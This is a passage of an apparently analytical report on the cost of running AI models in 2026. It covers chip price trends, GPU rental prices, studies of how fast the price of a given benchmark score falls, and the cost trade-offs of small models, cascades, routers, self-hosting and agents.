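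The risk is that the model in the chip goes out of date. After a year at the densing law's pace, a new model of the same size would be about eleven times as dense. That matters less for a narrow job that the old model already does well. In August, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, which would let customers run a fixed small model beside a larger one they can replace (AMD, 2026). No independent source seems to have published a cost per token for the HC1, so the saving is unproven.

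### Phones and laptops

Many phones and laptops now have a neural processing unit, or NPU, a small processor for AI arithmetic that uses little power. A Hugging Face user, julianmb, adapted MiniCPM5-2B to run on the NPU in an AMD laptop chip and measured about 63 tokens a second at 2 to 4 watts, using 1.88 gigabytes of memory. The rest of the laptop's processors stayed free for other work.

At 3 watts, generating a million tokens would take 4.4 hours and use 13 watt-hours of electricity, which costs about a quarter of a cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is one person's measurement and excludes the power used by the rest of the laptop. Still, the obstacle is memory rather than electricity, because the device has to hold the whole model and one user can't fill a batch.

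A desktop computer with several graphics cards can run larger models. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* describes four Intel workstation cards with 128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a 120-billion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists independent tests for data centres and phones, with laptop tests planned for late 2026. For now, most speeds quoted for laptops come from manufacturers and enthusiasts.

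### How fast chips are getting cheaper

Epoch AI measures the trend across all the AI chips sold in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

Performance here is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which makes chips designed for different precisions comparable. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. If a model kept using the same share of that peak performance, the hardware cost of each token would fall by about a third a year.

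Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Better chips have tended to cost more. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its 2016 launch, but it has about 200 times the performance.

Cheaper chips explain only part of the fall in the cost of running a model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, far more than the third a year that comes from cheaper chips. Some of the difference comes from smaller models, and some from running models more efficiently on existing chips. According to The Decoder, Nvidia raised its MLPerf throughput on DeepSeek-R1 2.7-fold in six months on the same GB300 hardware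 through software alone. Kim puts the resulting drop in cost per token at more than 60%. Nvidia's own engineers achieved this on one model, and the hardware was new, so its software probably had unusual room to improve. Even so, the six-month gain was larger than the gain from an average year of new chips.

### What happened to rents in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, just as the market changed direction. Most developers who don't own chips rent them by the hour, and rents depend on supply and demand as well as on what a chip can do.

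The usual price of a one-year H100 rental contract fell from $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in late 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The midpoint then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35 in March 2026, although the chip was three years old and most people in the market had expected prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Chips for rent without a contract sold out. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to demand for coding agents, open-weight models and AI-made images and video.

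Memory made the shortage worse. Epoch AI estimates that the fast memory used in AI chips grew from 52% of their component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that by early 2026 ordinary computer memory cost four or five times as much as a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Nvidia told large customers in August to expect servers shipping in early 2027 to cost over 15% more, again because of memory. Expensive memory adds most to the cost of running models with many total parameters, which strengthens the case for small models in data centres, but it also raises the price of a laptop with enough memory to run them.

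Chip rents were rising steeply by autumn. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that B200 rents rose 48% from late August, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the falling token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. For a while, the companies that sell tokens therefore absorbed much of the higher cost of chips, and their customers paid less.

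Rents then began to fall. By late November, an index of actual rental deals showed that the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, while the H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX offered at $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had noticed start-ups quietly trying to offload spare capacity. New US limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad should also free some for other customers. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

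Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. If chip rents keep falling, users will have less reason to switch, and a small model will save them fewer dollars even if the percentage saving stays the same.

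## How fast is the price of a given level of performance falling?

Chip rents rose and fell during 2026, but the price of reaching a given test score with a model kept dropping. Roodman (2026) estimated in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, that this price has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, it drops to about 8% of its starting level in a year, a roughly 13-fold fall. Other researchers have found slower falls, in one case far slower, largely because they measured a different price.

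### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman fixed a score, such as 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and found the cheapest way to reach it at each point in time. Roodman did this for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost is per question, so it includes every token a model writes.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

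That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest for scores that models have only just reached. The price drops 66% a quarter at first, a rate of 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, a rate of 4.7-fold a year. If the decline slows steadily between those two points, a score that costs $1 a question when it is new costs about 3 cents after one year and 0.3 cents after two. Nearly all the saving in dollars comes in the first year, which is roughly how long small models take to reach the same score.

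Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology push the price down. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical gains.

The pace also varies by subject, with prices falling 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold for games. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact, because benchmarks imperfectly reflect what people pay AI to do.

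An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The study tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write, so the newer estimate is the better guide.

### Separating chips, competition and everything else

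Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out why prices fall. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always from the cheapest provider, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks. Then they fitted

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. The key coefficient is β₂, which gives the change in cost over time at a fixed score. The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer has little reason to choose the others.

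To separate the causes, they compared how fast prices fell across all models and across open-weight models alone. Anyone with chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run. The fall in open-weight prices should therefore mostly reflect technology, and any additional fall across all models should reflect shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open-weight figure by the improvement in chips, using an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year. The table multiplies out their results for two of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and a set of AIME-style contest problems.

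| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Everything else | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total fall in a year | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues call the third row algorithmic progress and put it at about threefold a year. That figure is uncertain, because the 90% confidence intervals for the open-weight models run from about 2-fold to about 10-fold. The small competition effect on GPQA could therefore easily be noise. When the team included every open-weight model, even those that an earlier model had beaten, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than we would expect from cheaper chips alone. They suspect many developers were aiming at other things, such as speed. On the third benchmark, which tests whether models can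 fix real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but the data were too sparse to rule out the possibility that the price didn't fall.

They also found that the price dropped 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Roodman's slowdown would produce the same pattern, because models reached the low scores long ago.

### What smaller models contribute

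Suppose the price of a fixed score falls 13-fold a year while chips give 1.49 times as much computing per dollar, the growth Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. Then

13 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 8.7

so a nearly ninefold fall must come from something other than chips. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips, 1.36-fold, the remainder is about 9.6-fold. Dividing 8.7 by the two competition figures in the table leaves somewhere between 3.5-fold and 7.6-fold for better models and software. The range is rough, because it mixes studies that cover different periods and tests.

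Nobody has measured how much of that remainder comes from smaller models. Some of it comes from models that write fewer tokens and software that gets more tokens out of each chip. Gundlach and colleagues count all of these as "algorithmic progress", along with better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts.

In theory, shrinking models could account for the whole remainder, because the densing law's pace would cut the parameters needed for a given score almost 11-fold in a year. But the law leaves out models that reason before they answer, as most of the price record-holders do, and those can also get cheaper without getting smaller. Jean-Stanislas Denain gives an example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to get about 27% on the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million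 in December. The total cost fell roughly threefold even though each token cost nearly three times as much, so all of the saving came from writing fewer tokens.

Small models clearly matter at the cheaper end of the market. When Gundlach and colleagues plotted GPQA scores against cost in November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, and closed models had the highest scores. Among the open-weight models, dense ones were the cheapest way to get a low score but stopped improving at about 60% correct. Above that, mixtures of experts were the cheapest. The team doesn't treat this as a test of the designs, since the mixtures of experts were mostly newer and may also have been better trained.

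It isn't publicly known whether smaller models explain the falling cost of closed models. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall index score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. At the 66% quarterly fall that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores, a drop that large would take a little over five months. The drop probably took less time, since Astra seems to have been new when Artificial Analysis scored it in September. Sol may be a smaller model, but OpenAI has published neither model's size, and the saving could also come from shorter answers, better software or a lower profit margin.

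### Why the average price has fallen much more slowly

Statistical agencies usually measure software prices by following each product over time and averaging the price changes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied that method to 21,024 posted prices for AI models from February 2024 to August 2026 and found that prices had hardly changed. AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at the old price, and this method misses the improvement because it never compares the two models.

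Zhu therefore gave each model a capability score θ, estimated from 64 benchmarks, and fitted

log(price) = α + β × θ + δₜ

Here β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and δₜ is a separate number for each month t. Since the formula already accounts for capability, a fall in δₜ from one month to the next means that the price of a given level of capability fell. Zhu refitted the formula over successive 13-month windows because the premium for capability shrank over time.

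The results are in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms, so a fall of x log points multiplies the price by e^(−x). Small changes are almost the same in log points as in percentages, so a fall of 0.07 log points is about 7%, but a fall of 0.51 is 40% and a fall of 2.56 is 92%, or 13-fold. In the study's first version, from September 2026, Zhu estimated that prices fell by 0.10 log points a year like for like and by 0.73 after adjusting for quality. A November revision lowered these estimates to 0.07 and 0.51, with a range of 0.34 to 0.89 for the quality-adjusted figure.

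| What the study measures | Log points a year | Fall in a year | Fold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices, like for like (Zhu, November) | 0.07 | 7% | 1.07 |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu, November) | 0.51 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Cheapest way to a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.6 to 2.3 | 80 to 90% | 5 to 10 |
| Cheapest way to a fixed score (Roodman) | 2.6 | 92% | 13 |

A 40% fall and a 13-fold fall can both be right, because Zhu averages over the whole market and Roodman tracks the best value in it. If ten equally capable models each cost $1 and an eleventh, just as good, arrives at a thirteenth of the price, the lowest price falls 92%. The average price, calculated as a geometric mean, falls only 21% because the other ten models still cost $1. Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their own data, where the yearly fall on GPQA was 5.3-fold among the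 best-value models and 3.8-fold among all models.

The studies also use different units. Roodman measures the price per question and Zhu's main index measures the price per token, so the index does not count the savings when a model reaches the same answer in fewer tokens. Zhu also used list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers, for work that can wait and for text the model has already processed. Zhu expects that real prices fell faster than the index shows.

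A company that still pays for last year's model, or for a well-known one, has probably seen savings closer to Zhu's figure than to Roodman's. To get the 13-fold fall, a buyer has to keep switching to the cheapest model that reaches the score they need.

### How contaminated benchmarks change the answer

All of these estimates rely on test scores, which contamination (training on the test questions) can inflate. The capability scale relies on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Zhu tested whether models from different years with the same overall capability scored differently on any of these benchmarks, which could be a sign of contamination. Zhu could check nine of the ten this way, and six of those looked suspicious.

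Zhu then re-estimated everything without the six. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But in the September version, the quality-adjusted price fell 0.49 log points a year more slowly. Subtracting that from the original 0.73 leaves about 0.24, which reduces the annual fall from 52% to 21%.

The index moved so much because it depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. Shrinking every gap equally would make no difference, because β would grow to compensate. But the six old benchmarks accounted for much of the measured gap between one generation of models and the next. Without them, new models appear to improve less on old ones, so a new model at an old price looks like a smaller price cut.

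The check doesn't prove contamination, because models from different years differ in many ways and Zhu used the same data to choose which benchmarks to drop. For the oldest tests, such as MMLU, a better check is impossible because almost every model on sale came out after the questions were public. Zhu does show that a seemingly harmless choice of benchmarks can more than halve the measured fall in price.

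Roodman's estimate doesn't use Zhu's scale, but it has a related weakness. If the cheap models that set the price records owe part of their 75% score to familiarity with the questions, they are not quite as good as the older, more expensive models they matched. Denain similarly says that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle in use. Small models depend heavily on distillation, so the price of matching an older model's ability has probably fallen less than 13-fold a year.

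### Do reasoning models make every use expensive?

Zhu's September version also concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, but Zhu withdrew that result in the November revision. The September version's explanation was that reasoning models used more tokens as tokens got cheaper. With seven-month windows, the price per token fell 0.51 log points a year while the price per task rose 0.47, but the interval around the per-task estimate ran from −0.45 to 1.39. With 13-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token.

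A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use if it uses more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, and in 32% of the pairs, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more over all the tasks, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens. Token prices are therefore a bad guide to costs at any one moment. These results don't show that the cost of a task is rising over time, and two studies that count tokens, by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman, found steep falls in cost.

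Ord, whose estimates suggested that reinforcement learning was expensive for its return, is more pessimistic about the cost of using models. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Users have to pay for those longer outputs every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. If progress now comes from longer reasoning and not from bigger pretraining runs, each advance will add a continuing cost for users.

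Denain accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need more steps, but he objects to the word "lasting". Ord looked at models that were the best available when they came out, so he didn't count how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. Denain puts that fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that takes a $50,000 run today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. He expects prices to keep falling because of smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, more concise reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. He also thinks that Ord's figures for reinforcement learning rest on too little data, and that developers have probably become much better at it since o1 and o3.

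He also has doubts about his own side, because there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. If so, the price will fall more slowly once developers get near that size.

Which of them is right depends on what the buyer wants. Someone with a fixed job, such as sorting invoices, benefits from the falling prices Denain describes. Someone who always wants the best model faces rising prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because each improvement took many more tokens or a bigger model.

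Always buying last year's best performance costs much less than buying the current best, but the cost rises just as fast. Suppose the best model costs $1 a task now, the cost of the best rises 3-fold a year, and any given level of performance gets 10 times cheaper each year. Next year the best will cost $3 a task and this year's best will cost 10 cents. The year after, the best will cost $9 and the previous year's best will cost 30 cents. Buyers who stay a year behind always pay a thirtieth of the top price, but what they pay still triples every year. Users of small models, which trail the frontier by something like a year, are in this position if the performance they need rises as fast as the frontier does.

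### Are investors paying part of the price?

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have let AI companies run large losses. If companies sell below cost, part of the fall in price is a subsidy, and Lehr expects the price curve to look much flatter with the losses added back.

A subsidy lowers the price, but it speeds up the fall only if it keeps growing. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold over three years. If companies charged their full costs at the start and charge only half of them now, costs fell about 1,100-fold, or about 10-fold a year. Even if companies now charged only a tenth of the cost of running their models, that cost would have fallen about 6-fold a year.

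Open-weight models help show whether subsidies explain the falling prices, because many of the companies that sell access to them didn't develop them and have less reason to sell at a loss to win customers for the model. Their prices for a given score fell 4- to 5-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates. Some of these sellers also have investors' money to spend on growth, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that most of the fall would remain if the subsidies ended. Buyers who rely on the very cheapest offers could still see some prices go up.

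## When is a small model cheaper to deploy?

A model with a low price for its test score can still be expensive per finished task, because some of its answers will be wrong. A more expensive model or a person then has to redo the work, or somebody acts on a bad answer. A company that runs the model itself also pays for the machine while it sits idle.

### Trying the small model first

In a cascade, the small model answers first, some kind of check decides whether the answer is good enough, and a larger model takes over if it isn't. If the check accepts a share p of the small model's answers, the expected cost of a task is

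c_small + (1 − p) × c_large

where c_small and c_large are the costs of one answer from each model. If the small model costs 1 cent, the large one costs 10 cents and p is 80%, a task costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 cents, which is 70% less than always using the large model. The cascade breaks even when p equals c_small ÷ c_large, here 10%. Below that, the buyer pays more for the small model's attempts than they save.

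Chen, Zaharia and Zou made cascades well known with *FrugalGPT* (2023), which matched the best single model of the time at up to 98% lower cost. Fees for different models then varied by up to a factor of 100. Gains in later tests look smaller. Across five benchmarks in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), two-model cascades scored 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing more than two models added little. When a model has low confidence in an answer, larger models often get the question wrong too, so the extra attempts don't help.

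### The cost of checks and missed mistakes

The formula assumes that checking the model's output is free and always accurate. This is nearly true for a program with a good set of tests, but much less so for most office work. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) give the example of a model that reads invoices. Software can confirm that the date is a real date and the total is a number, but still accept the wrong account number.

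With these costs included, a task costs

c_small + c_check + (1 − a) × c_large + w × E

Here a is the share of the small model's answers that the check accepts, w is the share of all tasks on which it accepts a wrong answer, and E is the cost of one such mistake. Suppose the small model is right 80% of the time, as before, and the check costs 1 cent and accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then it accepts right answers on 76% of tasks and wrong answers on 4%, so a is 80% and w is 4%. The table assumes that the large model never makes a mistake, which favors the large model.

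| Cost of one missed mistake | Cascade, per task | Large model alone, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| 50 cents | 6 cents | 10 cents |
| $1.50 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| $10 | 44 cents | 10 cents |

The saving disappears once a missed mistake costs $1.50. It can also disappear if a person checks the answers. At $30 an hour and a minute per answer, each check costs 50 cents, so a checked answer from the large model costs 60 cents. Starting with the small model costs 51 cents, plus another 60 cents for the 20% of answers the large model has to redo, for an average of 63 cents. The small model would have to be right more than 85% of the time to save anything.

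In a test by Elbakoury and colleagues, a cascade from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to its stronger GPT-6.1 Sol cut the bill 2.19-fold, or 2.7-fold before counting the cost of checking.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) assigns dollar costs to mistakes and waiting time. On hard competition problems, it compares Alibaba's Qwen3 235B with cascades that pass only doubtful answers to Qwen3. If waiting cost nothing, using Qwen3 alone was generally better when a mistake cost more than 10 cents. If the user's time was worth $30 an hour, that threshold rose to $10 because Qwen3's long reasoning makes it slow.

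In one exception, a cascade that began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3 alone even when a mistake cost up to $10,000. Llama 405B was less accurate on the problems than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 but much better at detecting its own wrong answers, so detecting errors can matter more in a first model than accuracy. Llama 405B also graded the answers, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour. Neither Llama is a small model, so the result concerns cascades in general.

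Zellinger and Thomson advise businesses that automate meaningful human work to use the strongest model available, since a mistake usually costs far more than generating an answer. They estimate that an error in medical diagnosis costs about $333, based on American malpractice payouts. Their advice is weaker for tasks such as tagging support tickets, where a mistake may cost a few cents.

### Choosing a model before it answers

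A router reads each request and sends it to one model, which avoids paying for failed first attempts. If the large model costs 25 times as much per request as the small one and only 2% of requests need it, routing cuts the bill 16.9-fold compared with using the large model for every request. Elbakoury and colleagues show that the saving can be much smaller, because hard requests tend to be long. If the 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the bill falls only 1.46-fold.

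The router must also identify which requests are hard. Suppose the small model is right 90% of the time, the large one 99%, and the company needs 98%. A router that can't distinguish hard requests from easy ones has to send 89% of them to the large model, and saves about 11%.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tested all three options on the same tasks. The small model was Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and the large one was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

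| Set-up | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | 9.2 cents |
| Router choosing between the two | 80.0% | 2.6 cents |
| Nemotron alone | 77.7% | 0.6 cents |

Nemotron looks fifteen times cheaper, but it fails more often. By these figures, Nemotron alone is cheapest if a failed task costs less than about 70 cents, the router is cheapest between 70 cents and about a dollar, and Opus is cheapest above that. LangChain warns that its tasks were easy enough for all the models to do well, which leaves little room for a router to help. On harder work, the gap in completed tasks would probably be larger, and Opus would become cheapest at a lower cost per failure.

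### Renting a machine to run a small model

A company can also rent a machine and run an open-weight model itself. The cost is

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

A machine that costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour. A million tokens cost about 56 cents if the machine is always busy and about $5.60 if it is busy 10% of the time. A machine that works only during a 40-hour office week is busy 24% of the time, so a million tokens cost $2.33.

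Elbakoury and colleagues use representative prices for September 2026. A hosted small model costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while a frontier model costs $5 and $30. On output prices alone, the rented machine is cheaper than the hosted small model only if it is busy at least 46% of the time, which means generating about 40 million tokens a day. The hosted service's charge for input lowers that threshold somewhat.

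Staff can cost more than the machine. Renting the machine at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. If looking after the model takes a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, that adds $30,000. Even if the machine ran constantly, the total would then be $1.51 per million tokens, more than the hosted price.

Some companies host models anyway. Revolut, a British financial company, runs Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.3 on 56 of Nvidia's B200 chips for roughly 2,000 engineers, according to AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026), an account of a talk by Revolut's infrastructure leader, David Abitbol. The company first tried Anthropic's Claude Code, but some engineers ran up large bills without a clear return, so it set limits, and people began to save their tokens for difficult coding. Hale (2026), in *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*, reports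 that moving to its own models cut Revolut's coding costs.

At $10 an hour per chip, the low end of what SpaceX charged for small clusters in late 2026, 56 chips would cost about $409,000 a month, or around $200 per engineer. Revolut may well pay less. The cost stays the same however much the engineers use the model, so Revolut can predict it and has no reason to ration use. But a model that needs 56 data-centre chips isn't small, so this example supports hosting a model at high volume.

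For someone who already owns a suitable laptop, the electricity to run a small model can cost well under a cent per million tokens. Running it can be worthwhile even if one person doesn't make enough requests to fill a batch.

### How many everyday questions can local models answer?

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that can run on local machines, using about a million single questions, half of them from real ChatGPT conversations. They report that local models could answer 88.7% of the questions.

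That figure counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, so it assumes a perfect router that always picks a successful model. Lucky guesses also raise it. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this effect, which helped their local models collectively beat the best of three frontier models on some of the tests.

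The best single local model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3%. It counts as local because it uses fewer than 20 billion parameters per token, but it has about 120 billion in total, three times the limit for a small model here. Qwen3-14B, which is well within that limit, answered 60%. For open-ended chat, "answered" meant that an AI judge rated the reply at least as good as one from the large open model Qwen3-235B, which is a lower standard than matching the best closed models.

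The share of questions that the best local model answered more than doubled, from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024, but was still under half. Results also varied by type of question. The best local model handled 89% of chat requests but only 65% of a large set of reasoning problems.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then simulated a day with 80 million questions, divided between four small models on Apple computers and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A router that always chose the right model cut the cost by 73.8% compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B, and one that was right 80% of the time cut it by 59%. In the simulation, questions sent to the wrong model went back to the large one, so answer quality didn't fall. A real service would first have to notice the mistake, which brings back the cost of checking.

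### Small models inside agents

An agent is a program in which a model completes a task in a series of steps, such as searching files or calling other software. One task can involve dozens of model calls, so the price of each call matters. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from Nvidia, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that small models should handle most of these calls.

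Belcak and colleagues argue that small models can handle many of the calls an AI agent makes to a language model, because those calls are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command or filling in a template. The software around the model expects one exact format, and a small model trained only on that format may make fewer formatting errors than a general one. The agent's own records can supply the 10,000 to 100,000 examples needed to train it. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They would still use large models for open conversation and difficult planning.

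"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could handle about 60%, 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. These are judgements about how the agents work, and they have not been tested. The share of calls also overstates the saving if the easy calls are short. If small models at a twentieth of the price take over 60% of calls, and all calls are the same length, the bill falls 57%. If those calls contain only 20% of the tokens, it falls 19%.

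One objection to small models is that errors compound over the steps of a task, so a small gap between two models on single questions can become a large one on long jobs. Belcak and colleagues reply that good agents break work into steps simple enough for a small model, and that further training can make the model more reliable on each step. Checking each step also helps, if it can be done automatically.

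Chaos Labs' *Cortex Router on tau2-bench*, a test of the company's own router, shows how the cheapest model can end up being expensive. The benchmark simulates customer-service conversations in which the model must use software tools. The table's last column divides cost by success rate.

| Set-up | Success | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 20% | 10.3 cents | 52 cents |
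| GLM-5.2 | 83% | 30.7 cents | 37 cents |
| Kimi K3 | 87% | 41.3 cents | 48 cents |
| Router | 81% | 15.9 cents | 20 cents |

Qwen3.7 Plus costs a third as much as GLM-5.2 per attempt but 40% more per success. The 40% figure is optimistic because, as Zellinger and Thomson point out, a model that fails a question often keeps failing it. The router's result is a retrospective estimate from 100 tasks, so it needs to be confirmed on live work.

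Tools can improve a small model's answers, but they also add failures. In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) tested 27 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 20 sets of financial tasks. Each model worked alone, then as an agent with a calculator and search tools, then as a team of three specialists under a supervisor.

| Set-up | Runs that produced a valid response | Tokens per task |
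|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99.7% | 2,356 |
| One agent with tools | 79.9% | 8,040 |
| Team of agents | 72.0% | 14,618 |

The single agent gave the best answers overall, especially for summaries and question answering, while the team was barely better than the plain model. For simple jobs such as sorting texts by sentiment, the plain model was often best. Dividing tokens by completion rates gives about 4 times as many tokens per valid response with tools as with the plain model, and 9 times as many with a team. Many of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are probably more reliable. The study didn't include a large model, so its results can't be used to determine whether a small or large model would have been cheaper.

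Another objection is that large shared models are cheap per token because a busy provider can serve many users from one chip. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 requests at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as handling one at a time. An agent developer with several specialised small models may not get enough requests to keep any of them busy. Mixtures of experts weaken the price argument further. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, so a dense 7-billion-parameter model does about half as much arithmetic, rather than a tenth or a thirtieth.

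Several small models also need staff to monitor, retrain and replace them. Belcak and colleagues reply that set-up costs are falling and that newer software shares chips between models more flexibly, but they concede that on this point "the jury is still out". Their argument that small models are capable enough has held up better than their argument that they are cheaper.

Privacy can override both. In a letter that NVIDIA published alongside the paper, a reader, Alexei Novikov, pointed out that many financial institutions can't send customer data to outside services. They can't use a cheap hosted model, and a small model may be the only one they can afford to run themselves.

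Small models have shown encouraging results for narrow work in banking. *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model from the banking software company Backbase resolved 7.1 percentage points more customer queries than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over seven months at a large American institution. Backbase ran the study on its own product, and GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the study appeared.

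Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, came close to matching a frontier model on a banking benchmark by rewriting the instructions for each cheaper model and, in one version, sending difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% excludes developers' time, and the method needs a reliable way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If a company spends $1,000 a month on the frontier model, it would save $930 a month and recover the cost of $5,000 of developer time in about five and a half months. If it spends $100 a month, that would take about four and a half years, and it would probably have changed models by then.

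### What buyers could get in 2026

During 2026, hosted models became so cheap that it got harder to justify running a small model oneself. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that in one week of September, OpenAI halved the cost of GPT-6 Sol and Luna for its top business customers compared with the previous versions, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Mid-priced models also took over work that had gone to flagships. Martindale (2026) writes in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that they offer 90% of a flagship's capability for a sixth of the cost.

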